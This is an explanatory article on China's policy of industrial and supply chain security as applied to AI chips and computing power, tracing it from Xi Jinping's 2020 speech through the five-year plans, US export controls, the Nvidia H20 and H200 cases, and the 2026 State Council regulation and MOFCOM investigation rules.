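# China's concept of "industrial and supply chain security" applied to chips and compute

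## What does "industrial and supply chain security" mean, and where did it come from?

Industrial and supply chain security (*chanyelian gongyinglian anquan*, 产业链供应链安全) is the Chinese policy concept that national security includes the country's ability to keep making and obtaining essential goods, even when a foreign government tries to stop it. Xi Jinping, China's leader, set out the reasoning in an April 2020 speech, and the Chinese Communist Party has included the aim in its main planning documents since. The concept covers goods from face masks to machine tools, but security is hardest to achieve in semiconductors and computing power, because China has long relied on a small number of foreign firms for them. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on industrial and supply chain security.

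### Two chains in one AI chip

The Chinese term combines two concepts that English speakers tend to conflate. The industrial chain (产业链, sometimes translated as "production chain") consists of the linked stages and industries across a national economy that turn research, materials and equipment into a finished product. The supply chain (供应链) consists of the suppliers and routes through which firms get their materials, parts, equipment and services.

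The industrial chain for an AI chip, the kind of processor that trains and runs AI models, is the sequence of stages from designing the chip to running it in a data center. Engineers lay out the chip's circuits with specialized design software. A factory prints those circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Other firms make the stacks of fast memory that feed the processor data, and a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory together on one base. A server maker builds the packaged chip into a server, and an operator runs thousands of these servers in a data center. A planner asks which of these stages firms in China can carry out, and how well.

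Questions about the supply chain are more specific, such as who will renew the design software license next year, which company ships the memory and through which port, and whose engineer repairs the lithography machine when it breaks down.

The industrial chain and the supply chain can fail independently. A country with a capable firm at every stage of production can still lose a month's output because one plant burned down. A country may also receive imported lithography machines on time for decades even though no one at home can build them. That gap in its industrial chain does no harm until the seller, or the seller's government, refuses to deliver. Supply chain weaknesses are also quicker to fix, since a buyer can add a second supplier or a stockpile in months, while a missing industry takes many years to build.

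### What Xi said in April 2020

On 10 April 2020, Xi told the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, a Party body for economic policy, that the pandemic was a "stress test under actual combat conditions" (Xi 2020, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*). China had done well on part of the test, raising its daily production capacity for face masks from 10 million at the end of January to 500 million. Xi attributed this to a complete industrial system and the state's power to mobilize it. But the epidemic had also exposed hidden risks in industrial and supply chains, and Xi drew two standards from that.

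The milder standard applies to important products and supply channels in general. Each should have "at least one alternative source", so that together they form an industrial backup system. The wording does not require the alternative to be Chinese. For fields that bear on national security, Xi also asked for a domestic supply system that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that no foreign party can withhold or disable it. This system should be able to run on its own at critical moments, and the economy should work normally "in extreme situations". Xi did not specify these situations, but they could include war, blockade and sweeping sanctions.

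Both standards are part of a larger argument that China "should not and cannot" return to its old growth model, in which it imported raw materials, manufactured goods and exported them. Xi instead wanted new industrial chains with more innovation and import substitution, and he described the work as having two parts.

The concept has two halves. The first is reducing China's dependence on other countries, known in Chinese as "making up the short boards", after the barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. The second is increasing other countries' dependence on China, or "lengthening the long boards". For this half, Xi named high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment as sectors where China should hold its lead along the entire chain, and spoke of forging "assassin's mace" technologies, an idiom for a decisive weapon held in reserve.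 He wanted foreign industrial chains to depend more tightly on China so that it could deter supply cutoffs and retaliate against them.

This last sentence has appeared in two English translations, and both are misleading. The translation published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes China forming deterrent capabilities "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", so a reader would take the policy for a plan of attack. The Chinese (对外方人为断供) means the reverse, a deterrent against foreigners who deliberately cut off supply. The official English edition of *Major Issues* (Xi, 2021) correctly describes a deterrent against "attempts by other countries to sever our supply chains", but it softens the clause before it. The Chinese refers to tightening the dependence of international chains on China, while the official translation says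 only that China should deepen its "involvement in global industrial chains". A reader might therefore miss that the policy relies on other countries' dependence at all.

### Deterrent or weapon

A few paragraphs later in the same speech, Xi described industrial and supply chains as a global public good, said China must "resolutely oppose" their politicization and weaponization, and called for international rules to keep non-economic factors out of them. This seems at odds with his earlier reference to an assassin's mace.

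It fits if the policy is meant to deter others from acting first. On this reading, China would cut nobody off unprompted but would keep the ability to retaliate, so a government considering cutting China off might decide against it. The Chinese wording favors this interpretation, since the sentence on deterrence is about deterring foreign cutoffs.

Xi's position can be called inconsistent because he proposed to increase other countries' dependence on China in peacetime, in advance of any cutoff and for a strategic purpose, which is close to what most people would mean by politicizing a supply chain. He also did not define a cutoff, or say who decides that one has happened or how large the response may be. Washington presents its export controls as protection of its own security, but Beijing can regard them as the first move. Without an agreed test, both governments can believe that they are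 only retaliating. Some analysts doubt that China's purpose is defensive at all. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Five Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* describes a decade-long redesign of the Chinese economy around self-reliance and "long-term systemic confrontation".

As a statement of intent, the speech better supports the deterrence reading. But foreign buyers have to consider more than intent. A manufacturer that cannot get a component outside China is equally exposed under either reading, so it has the same reason to look for another source. If enough buyers do so, the deterrent weakens. Xi's two aims therefore conflict over time, because other governments can adopt the first aim themselves to escape the second.

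### From the speech to the plans

The public did not see the speech for more than six months. TechCentral's *China's Xi wants to diversify supply chains amid US curbs* (2020) carried a news agency report that *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal, published it only at the end of October and did not explain the delay. That same week, the Party's Central Committee approved its proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025. For each five-year plan, the Party issues a proposal, and the government then writes a longer outline for the legislature to adopt.

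The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), restates Xi's argument as planning goals. Its passage on industrial and supply chains commits China to "independent controllability", security and high efficiency. The passage includes both halves of Xi's speech, phrased as forging strengths and remedying shortcomings. It adds diversification and international cooperation on industrial security, but does not mention deterrence or foreigners' dependence on China.

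The outline of March 2021 acknowledged a trade-off between security and efficiency. In the English text posted by the Fujian provincial government (2021), planners promise to "pursue both economic efficiency and security" in the chains. They also promise to guide key links "to remain in China", a commitment absent from the proposal's passage on the chains. The list of sectors in which China should dominate the whole chain differs slightly from Xi's, with shipbuilding in place of communications equipment. The translations again differ on the central term. CSET's *14th Five Year Plan* uses "independent controllability", while the Fujian text refers to supply chains "not subject to disruptions and outside interference", which is a fair description of what Chinese officials mean by the term.

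The phrase became shorter at the Party Congress of October 2022, the five-yearly meeting that sets the Party's general line. The proposal and the outline had treated the chains chiefly as a matter of modernizing industry. In the economic chapter of *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China*, Xi (2022) promised to make them "more resilient and secure", but he also listed "key industrial and supply chains" alongside food, energy and resources in the chapter on national security. The word "key" limited the scope, since no state can guard every chain as a matter of national security.

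The Third Plenum of July 2024, a Central Committee meeting on economic reform, shifted attention from the goal to the means of achieving it. According to the Chinese government's English summary of the communique, the Party would improve "institutions and mechanisms" for, among other things, "enhancing the resilience and security of industrial and supply chains". The full resolution called for faster work on chains that are "self-supporting and risk-controllable", as translated in Caixin Global's *Plenum Explained* (2024), or "independent and controllable", as translated in BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024), and singled out certain chains, including integrated circuits. It was also the first such resolution with a separate section on national security, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *At China's Third Plenum Xi Jinping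 Stays the Course*.

The vocabulary had settled by the Fourth Plenum of October 2025. The CPC Central Committee called for industrial chains that are "more self-supporting and risk-resilient" in its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025). The phrase appears in a paragraph on mining, metallurgy, chemicals, textiles and other old industries, so the aim clearly extends beyond high technology. The security chapter repeats the 2022 list and adds "backup plans for key industries" and a "strategic hinterland", the interior regions that could keep production going if the coast could not. This revives Xi's industrial backup system of 2020 as a national security task.

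China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages* reported that the draft included a stronger "response mechanism" for supply chain security. The State Council's regulation, Order 834, was signed less than three weeks after the vote.

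### Security doctrine and neighboring ideas

The concept is part of comprehensive national security (总体国家安全观), the doctrine that Xi introduced in 2014 and that official translators now call a "holistic approach". It extends national security far beyond armies and borders. In the 2022 report, Xi called the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the fundamental task, and economic security the foundation, with military, technological, cultural and social security as pillars. Industrial and supply chains fall under economic security, and those for advanced technology also fall under technological security. Under this doctrine, officials can justify subsidizing a domestic supplier as a security measure, even when that supplier charges more than its foreign rival.

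A companion formula, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), is meant to limit such spending. It appears in the guiding principles of the 2020 proposal, and in 2025 the CPC Central Committee restated it as a two-way duty, in which growth should strengthen security and security should give growth a safe setting. The formula does not specify how much growth a ministry should give up for a second source of some chemical. In 2020 Xi leaned toward caution, at least on disaster reserves, and preferred to prepare for ten emergencies even if nine never came. Western critics often find contradictions of this kind in Party documents, between self-reliance and openness or between security and growth. The Council on Geostrategy's *Understanding Xi Jinping's 'reform and opening up'* replies that the Party is less troubled by them, because contradiction is an essential part of communist dialectics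 and leaders expect to manage such tensions rather than remove them. Even so, the formula gives a company little help in predicting which goal will take priority in a given case.

Three related ideas overlap with supply chain security enough to be confused with it. When the 14th Five-Year Plan appeared, the political scientist Minxin Pei listed technological self-sufficiency, secure supply chains and growth through domestic demand as distinct efforts to strengthen economic security (*Threading the Needle*, 2021).

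Self-reliance is the older, wider policy of developing key science and technology at home. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) records Xi calling for it two years before the pandemic, on a visit to high-tech facilities, where he praised what China had achieved in Cold War isolation. Supply chain security is one argument for self-reliance, but a measure can help one without helping the other. Adding a second foreign supplier meets the "alternative source" standard without making China more self-reliant. When Chinese engineers design a chip that a foreign factory makes, the design advances self-reliance, but the chip's supply is still insecure.

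Dual circulation (双循环) is the idea that growth should come mainly from the domestic market, with trade and foreign investment reinforcing that market. Xi discussed it under a separate heading in the April 2020 speech, on domestic demand. It is still linked to supply chain security, because Xi expected a smoothly running domestic market to exert a "gravitational force" on the world's resources, and foreign firms' reliance on Chinese customers is another form of foreign dependence on China.

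The concept closest to industrial and supply chain security is ordinary supply chain resilience, and Party documents put the words "resilience" and "security" side by side. Careful companies build resilience by holding stock, qualifying several suppliers and planning for earthquakes and closed ports. This planning assumes that shocks are accidents and that they hit suppliers more or less independently. Industrial and supply chain security also accounts for an opponent who picks the most damaging product to withhold and can stop many suppliers at once. For example, buying AI chips from three companies protects a Chinese data center well against a factory fire, but gives it no protection against a cutoff if all three must obey the same foreign export law.

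## Why does China treat chips and compute as security matters?

Chinese leaders have not set out the case for chips in one place, but their speeches, plans and trade statements add up to an argument with four steps:

1. China's economy and armed forces depend on advanced chips and on the AI that runs on them.
2. Foreign firms and governments control chokepoints in the supply of both. A chokepoint is a product with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can stop others' production.
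3. The United States has shown that it will use these chokepoints.
4. A secure domestic supply is therefore worth a higher price.

### Dependence and chokepoints

China depends on chips because cars, phone networks, power grids and missiles all contain them. The claim that it depends on AI chips is partly a forecast. Most Chinese businesses managed without large AI models a few years ago, so a cutoff today would reduce China's future growth more than its present output. But the government is working to deepen the dependence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes an "AI+" initiative that would bring AI into factories, power grids, clinics, schools and policing, all of which would then need compute, the computing power that AI chips supply.

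The Congressional Research Service describes the technologies in the plan as joint civilian and military priorities. US officials defend their export controls by arguing that advanced AI chips would strengthen China's armed forces, so both governments see the chips as militarily valuable.

The chip supply chain also has real chokepoints. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory placed beside them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and many developers' reliance on its software strengthens its position.

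These companies are based in several countries, but US export law applies well beyond American firms. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip made abroad may need a US license if the factory uses American software or equipment, as almost every advanced factory does.

### The record of US controls

| Date | US measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The Commerce Department puts Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List | US firms need a license to supply Huawei |
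| May and August 2020 | The department extends the license requirement to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with US technology | TSMC stops supplying Huawei in September |
| October 2022 | New rules restrict advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | Nvidia designs slower chips for Chinese buyers |
| October 2023 | The department redraws its performance limits | The slower chips need licenses too, and Nvidia designs the H20 |
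| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Chinese designers lose legal access to a key part of AI chips |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a license for the H20 | H20 sales to China stop |
| May to July 2025 | Washington restricts chip design software, then relents after trade talks | Sales resume within weeks |
| July 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20 again | Nvidia may resume sales |
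| December 2025 and January 2026 | President Trump says he will allow the more powerful H200, and the department begins reviewing applications individually | Ten Chinese firms later receive US approval |

The Huawei case is the clearest example of the foreign cutoff that Xi discussed in April 2020. After the 2019 listing, Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them. The US extended its rules in 2020, starting five weeks after Xi's speech, and the Taiwanese company had to stop making chips for Huawei.

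US officials have long replied that they restrict only a narrow range of advanced technology with military uses, an approach they called a "small yard" with a "high fence". This defense has some merit, since China still imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, most of them ordinary chips that the controls never covered. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) rejects it entirely. In June 2026, after the US Commerce Department moved to close what it saw as loopholes, a MOFCOM spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

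The spokesperson gave no examples, but the record contains several. The US rules on Huawei hurt its phone business as well as its other businesses. Since 2022, an online shop in China has needed the same license as a weapons laboratory for a top AI chip, because either buyer could use the chip and Washington has little means of checking where it ends up. Washington has also changed the limits repeatedly, so chips that Nvidia had designed to be legal became illegal a year or two later. In 2025, Washington restricted chip design software during a dispute over Chinese rare earths, then lifted the restriction as part of a settlement, which is hard to reconcile with a purely military purpose.

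The American reply therefore answers the charge that Washington wants to cut China off from chips in general. It does little to reassure a Chinese planner, who needs to know whether Washington can stop a particular supply at short notice and might do so. Even the relaxations of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of that risk, because Washington granted access by announcement and could withdraw it the same way.

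China's policy began before the controls, so American critics can fairly say that Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips anyway. The Congressional Research Service dates the drive for "indigenous" innovation to 2006, and China set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the Huawei listing. The controls made the policy more urgent and gave Chinese companies that had been happy with foreign suppliers their own reason to cooperate.

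### Is domestic supply worth the price?

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that China should make its own chips because it could lose access to foreign ones. Buyers do not use up AI chips as they do oil or grain. A chip that a data center installs in 2026 will keep working for years after a cutoff, so China could try to become more secure by importing as many foreign chips as possible while it can.

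One reason is that a foreign party might be able to disable imported chips remotely. Another is that imports take customers away from Chinese chipmakers, who need revenue and feedback from demanding users to improve. This second reason is the infant-industry argument, whose usual weakness is that protected firms may never catch up. Its strength depends on how likely a long cutoff is and how fast domestic suppliers learn, and officials have published no estimate of either.

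Meanwhile, AI companies bear much of the cost. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites one person familiar with the market who said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's own import limits contributed to the increase, along with surging demand and the US controls.

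### From the 14th plan to the 15th

The 14th Five-Year Plan listed integrated circuits among seven frontier technologies, after AI and quantum information. It called for progress in design tools, manufacturing equipment, materials, advanced processes and memory. Computing power had no chapter of its own and appeared mainly as infrastructure, in commitments to data center clusters, supercomputers and better scheduling of the load between them.

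The 15th plan lists chips first among six technologies for which the government will adopt "unconventional measures" (or "extraordinary measures", in the Congressional Research Service's translation) to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" along the full chain. The other five are machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The plan never defines "unconventional measures", and the methods listed afterward are fairly familiar: prizes, subsidies paid after results, open competitions for projects, special arrangements for assigning skilled people, and security assessments of technology and the economy. The wording probably matters most as an instruction to officials and state lenders about how much cost and risk they may accept.

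Elsewhere in EUCLERA's translation, planners list more specific aims, which are to improve both mature and advanced manufacturing processes, speed up work on equipment and materials, and develop high-performance processors, high-density memory and AI chips with the software to run them. They set no targets for any of this. The plan's table of twenty main indicators includes binding security targets for grain and energy capacity but none for chips or computing power, so the public has no official way to measure success.

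Computing power now appears in a chapter title alongside algorithms and data. The government promises more national computing hubs, feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters, and nationwide monitoring and scheduling. It also encourages agencies to buy computing as a service and firms to lease it, and wants to lower costs for smaller businesses. The same passage calls for an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, which extends Xi's stricter 2020 standard to compute policy.

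Some readers see a shift in the Five-Year Plan from making chips to deploying AI. They can point to the separate chapter on "AI+", which lists many uses, and to the timetable that officials gave in March 2026. *Five-Year Plan Focuses on Industrial System and Opening Up* (Hope, 2026) reports that officials placed integrated circuits among the industries to develop in the medium term, behind next-generation information technology and new energy. It also notes that the chapter on industry now precedes the one on innovation for the first time under Xi.

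But chips still seem to be a priority in the plan. They moved to the top of the list for exceptional effort, and Hope finds that the title of the innovation chapter now includes "self-reliance", where the previous two plans had "innovation-driven development". Hope also cautions that chapter order cannot prove a change of strategy. More likely, China has added AI deployment to its goal of self-sufficiency and intends deployment to help pay for it, because every hospital or factory that adopts AI is a potential customer for Chinese chips. The two goals conflict only while those chips are scarce or inferior, because a firm in a hurry to deploy AI would then rather buy from Nvidia.

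### Paying for supply and steering demand

On the supply side, the best-known instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", through which the state buys stakes in chip companies. The first phase raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and the second about 204 billion in 2019. The third, registered in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), is slightly larger than the first two combined and has a 15-year term. The finance ministry is the third phase's largest shareholder, and the big state banks also contributed. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several people who had run the Big Fund, including its former president.

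Factories also need buyers, and the government has used both published rules and quiet instructions to provide them. Since January 2026, procurement rules have let public buyers deduct 20 percent from the price of a domestic product when comparing it with a foreign one. A Chinese server priced at 120 yuan is therefore treated as if it were priced at 96, and beats an imported one at 100 on price. This rule puts the fourth step of the argument into law, although "domestic" here means made in China, so a foreign-owned factory can qualify. Under separate standards from December 2023, government offices were to favor computers with processors that a state testing center had approved as safe and reliable.

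The published documents on AI infrastructure are more general. In June 2026 the industry ministry issued guidelines with 17 tasks for combining AI with telecommunications and computing networks, with goals for 2028 and 2030 (Global Times, *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, 2026).

The strictest purchasing instructions are known only from press reports. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) carried a Reuters report that new data centers with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. Regulators had reportedly ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Many outlets repeated the story, but it rests on two unnamed sources.

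A still larger plan was in draft in June 2026. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the state planning agency wanted to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, run mostly by state telecoms companies. Local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the core technology, including AI chips. That requirement seems looser than the total ban reported seven months earlier, but it may also cover networking and other equipment, and nobody outside the government can compare the two properly without the texts. The proposed budget is nearly six times that of the chip fund's third phase. Much of it would go on buildings and power, but the chip orders could still matter more to Chinese chipmakers than the state's investment in them.

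Unpublished guidance suits the government because officials can relax it without admitting a reversal, and foreign governments have no text to challenge. It is awkward for companies, which may have to cancel an order based on a conversation.

### Micron and the H20

China can also discourage purchases of foreign chips by finding fault with their security. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a review of Micron, an American memory chip maker. On 21 May it said Micron's products had serious security problems that endangered the supply chain of China's critical information infrastructure, which covers systems such as telecoms and banking networks whose failure would harm the country. It told the operators of that infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.

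The CAC published the verdict but no technical findings, so outsiders could not judge it. The review began less than six months after the US chip rules of October 2022, and many foreign observers took it for retaliation. Micron was also a convenient choice, because Chinese buyers could get similar memory from South Korean and domestic suppliers. The case is therefore a poor test of how much China would sacrifice for security. The H20 is a better test, because Chinese companies badly wanted it.

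Nvidia created the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The chip had roughly 15 percent of the raw computing speed of Nvidia's H100, but its fast memory made it good at inference, the work of running a finished AI model. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to late April 2025, before Washington imposed the license requirement. Washington relented in July, and about two weeks later, on 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks", as translated in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

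The CAC's public case was weak. Its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was "mature". Neither point shows that the H20 contained such functions. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Still, the worry about future chips was reasonable, because members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks. A remote shutdown function would also defeat the strategy of stockpiling foreign chips.

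Press reports in August 2025 described officials urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Orders nearly stopped, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter to late October, although Washington had begun to issue licenses by then.

Beijing's coolness may have had more than one cause. Officials may have believed the security allegation, wanted to reserve customers for Chinese chipmakers, or sought leverage in trade talks. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, the kind of dependence Xi wanted to escape.

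Whatever the mix of motives, access to the H20 did not meet Xi's standard of an "independent and controllable" supply in fields that bear on national security. Washington had stopped and restarted the supply within three months, and Chinese officials could not satisfy themselves that no one abroad could switch the chips off. A license solved neither problem, even if the H20 was a useful import.

### The H200 and the position in late 2026

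Beijing gave up more by holding back the H200 than by refusing the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. The H200 is an older Nvidia product, but according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, Chinese alternatives have yet to match some of its capabilities, particularly when developers combine it with Nvidia's software. Washington eased its rules for the H200 in January 2026, but Beijing still held it back.

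By July Beijing had begun to relax its position. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of the chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted by Feng called the plan a compromise, intended to ease a shortage of chips for training advanced models while domestic manufacturers caught up. Other press accounts put the likely total below 200,000 chips and said officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing has not published any of these terms.

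In mid-July a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent won approval for the first deliveries in August, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for large-scale import.

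On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason for the halt and had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's family there in the quarter to 25 October. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that Nvidia left such sales out of its next forecast. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 per chip, and an H200 normally costs tens of thousands. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stockpile's value elsewhere, or the stockpile estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

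Chinese companies have meanwhile looked for other foreign chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Beijing could still block the cards. If it admits them, it will be accepting much of the dependence it avoided by blocking the H200, presumably because Chinese factories cannot yet meet demand.

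## How can China investigate and retaliate in the name of supply chain security?

China's import limits and purchasing rules mostly bind Chinese buyers, but a State Council regulation, Order 834, also covers foreign governments and companies. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 31 March 2026, and it took effect on publication a week later. Some of its 18 articles prepare China to withstand a supply cutoff, and others let ministries investigate and punish whoever causes one.

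### Preparing for a cutoff

Article 7 requires ministries to draw up and update a list of key sectors, and to keep materials, technology, equipment and products moving in those sectors. Ministries' duties under the next four articles include promoting information sharing within the listed sectors (Article 8), monitoring supply channels and issuing warnings (Article 9), and building up reserves (Article 10).

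The reserves include stored goods and spare production capacity. A chip factory could store replacement parts fairly easily, but spare capacity would be expensive because the factory needs to run nearly full to recover the cost of its machines.

Article 11 lets the State Council direct deliveries, release reserves and organize production and transport when trouble in a key sector endangers the economy, social stability or national security. Companies must cooperate. Ordering a data center to give its computing time to a priority user would seem to fit this wording, although the article does not mention computing.

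Order 834 names no sector and does not require ministries to publish the list. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a commentary by the law firm Zhong Lun that includes an English translation of the order, noted that details of the list had yet to be clarified. It is unclear whether ministries have completed one since. Press commentary has mentioned integrated circuits, which are a safe guess given their priority in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Computing power is a less certain candidate.

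The list matters for stockpiles and emergency orders, but it does not limit retaliation. Articles 14 and 15, which authorize investigations and retaliation, cover harm to China's industrial and supply chains in general. Article 16 requires everyone in China to carry out the resulting measures.

### How an investigation works

MOFCOM supplied the procedure in June 2026. The 22 articles of the Investigation Measures, published in MOFCOM's *商务部公告2026年第24号 公布《产业链供应链安全调查工作办法》* (2026), lay out roughly these steps:

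1. A Chinese company or other organization sends MOFCOM written evidence, directly or through its provincial commerce department. MOFCOM can also act without a complaint.
2. MOFCOM decides whether to open a case and publishes a notice if it does.
3. Investigators question the parties, copy documents, send out questionnaires, hold hearings and visit sites. They can travel abroad unless the host government objects.
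4. The foreign party may submit a defense. If it withholds information or obstructs the inquiry, MOFCOM may decide on the facts it already has.
5. MOFCOM publishes a finding on harm and, with other ministries, chooses the penalties. It can end the case early if the foreign party changes its conduct or reaches a settlement.

Under the Investigation Measures, China can investigate foreign governments and international organizations for discriminatory restrictions on China that violate international law and the basic norms of international relations. It can also investigate foreign companies and individuals for violating "normal market transaction principles", interrupting normal dealings with Chinese parties or discriminating against them. For companies and individuals, the conduct must also cause or threaten "substantial" harm to China's industrial and supply chain security.

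Under Article 4, MOFCOM may assess harm by considering the security of important materials, technology, funds, data, people and projects, and whether goods, people, money and data still flow smoothly. It may also consider China's international competitiveness and "development potential", and any other relevant circumstances. The article sets no thresholds or weights for these factors. "Development potential" is especially broad because it could cover a refusal to supply technology that Chinese companies have never had.

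Penalties for governments include trade bans, special fees, and countermeasures against organizations and individuals that helped make or carry out the restriction. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can bar companies from trading with China, investing there or dealing with anyone there, and can deny their staff entry or residence. These penalties can extend to businesses that the companies control or helped set up. A Chinese firm that ignores the penalties may lose access to public contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers.

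The Investigation Measures set no deadline for a case, no standard of proof, and no appeal procedure. MOFCOM therefore has great discretion over how a case ends and how long the threat of penalties lasts.

### A toolmaker withdraws its engineers

Suppose a European company maintains the etching machines in a chip factory in Wuhan. The US government adds the factory to its Entity List, and the company's spare parts contain enough American technology that it needs a US license to ship them. The company withdraws its engineers, stops shipping parts and switches off remote diagnostics. Within weeks, the machines drift out of adjustment and the factory scraps more of its output.

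The factory can complain to MOFCOM about both the US government and the company. MOFCOM could treat the US listing as a discriminatory restriction by a foreign state, since Chinese officials already describe American chip controls in similar terms. The company's withdrawal would fall separately under the rules for foreign companies.

Neither Order 834 nor the Investigation Measures define "normal market transaction principles". The factory would argue that the company broke their service contract. The company would probably reply that the contract lets it suspend work when export law requires it to, and that following such a clause is normal business. Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that cutting off Chinese customers to comply with the Entity List risks triggering an investigation. But the text makes obeying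 foreign law neither an offense nor a defense, so MOFCOM could accept either argument.

An earlier case suggests that China would prefer to accuse a company of violating normal market principles, interrupting transactions and discriminating against Chinese companies. In September 2024, China began investigating PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, over its treatment of products linked to Xinjiang. US law restricts sourcing from Xinjiang because of forced labor. MOFCOM put PVH on its "unreliable entity list" in February 2025 on those grounds, according to Zhong Lun.

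The factory would have little trouble proving an interruption. Under Article 4, the parts and know-how count as important materials and technology, while the engineers' visits and the diagnostic data count as flows. Any customers the factory loses could count as damage to competitiveness. The company's best argument is that harm to one factory is not substantial harm to China. That argument would be fairly convincing if the factory made ordinary power chips that many others make, but much less so if it made memory for Chinese AI processors. MOFCOM could also rely on a threat of harm, for instance that the company may withdraw from other factories next.

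To defend itself, the company might have to hand over correspondence with US officials or technical records that US law restricts. If it refuses, MOFCOM can decide the case using the evidence it already has, much of which will have come from the factory.

China would have trouble choosing a penalty for a foreign company that drew a complaint by cutting off supplies to Chinese factories. Barring the company from selling to China would cut off other Chinese factories too. Restricting its purchases of Chinese materials or its executives' visits would harm China less.

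The company now risks penalties in China if it stays away, and heavy fines or prosecution in the United States if it resumes service without a license. It can apply to Washington for a license, submit a defense to MOFCOM, or ask MOFCOM to consult the US government. Akin suggests that engagement may win a company an exemption in some cases. The Investigation Measures provide no exemption procedure, but they let MOFCOM suspend a case whenever it considers this necessary, so it could hold off on penalties without dropping the case.

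### Pressure over chips in practice

MOFCOM appears not to have used these powers yet. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no case under the Investigation Measures, although MOFCOM has opened several other investigations with similar names.

| Type of investigation | Opened | Target | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination | September 2025 | US measures against China's chip industry | Foreign Trade Law |
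| Anti-dumping | September 2025 | Certain American analog chips | Anti-dumping rules |
| Trade barrier (two cases) | March 2026 | US measures that disrupt supply chains or trade in green products | Trade barrier rules |
| National security in foreign trade | August 2026 | Imported printers and copiers with foreign software | Foreign Trade Law |
| Supply chain security | No case reported | None | Order 834 |

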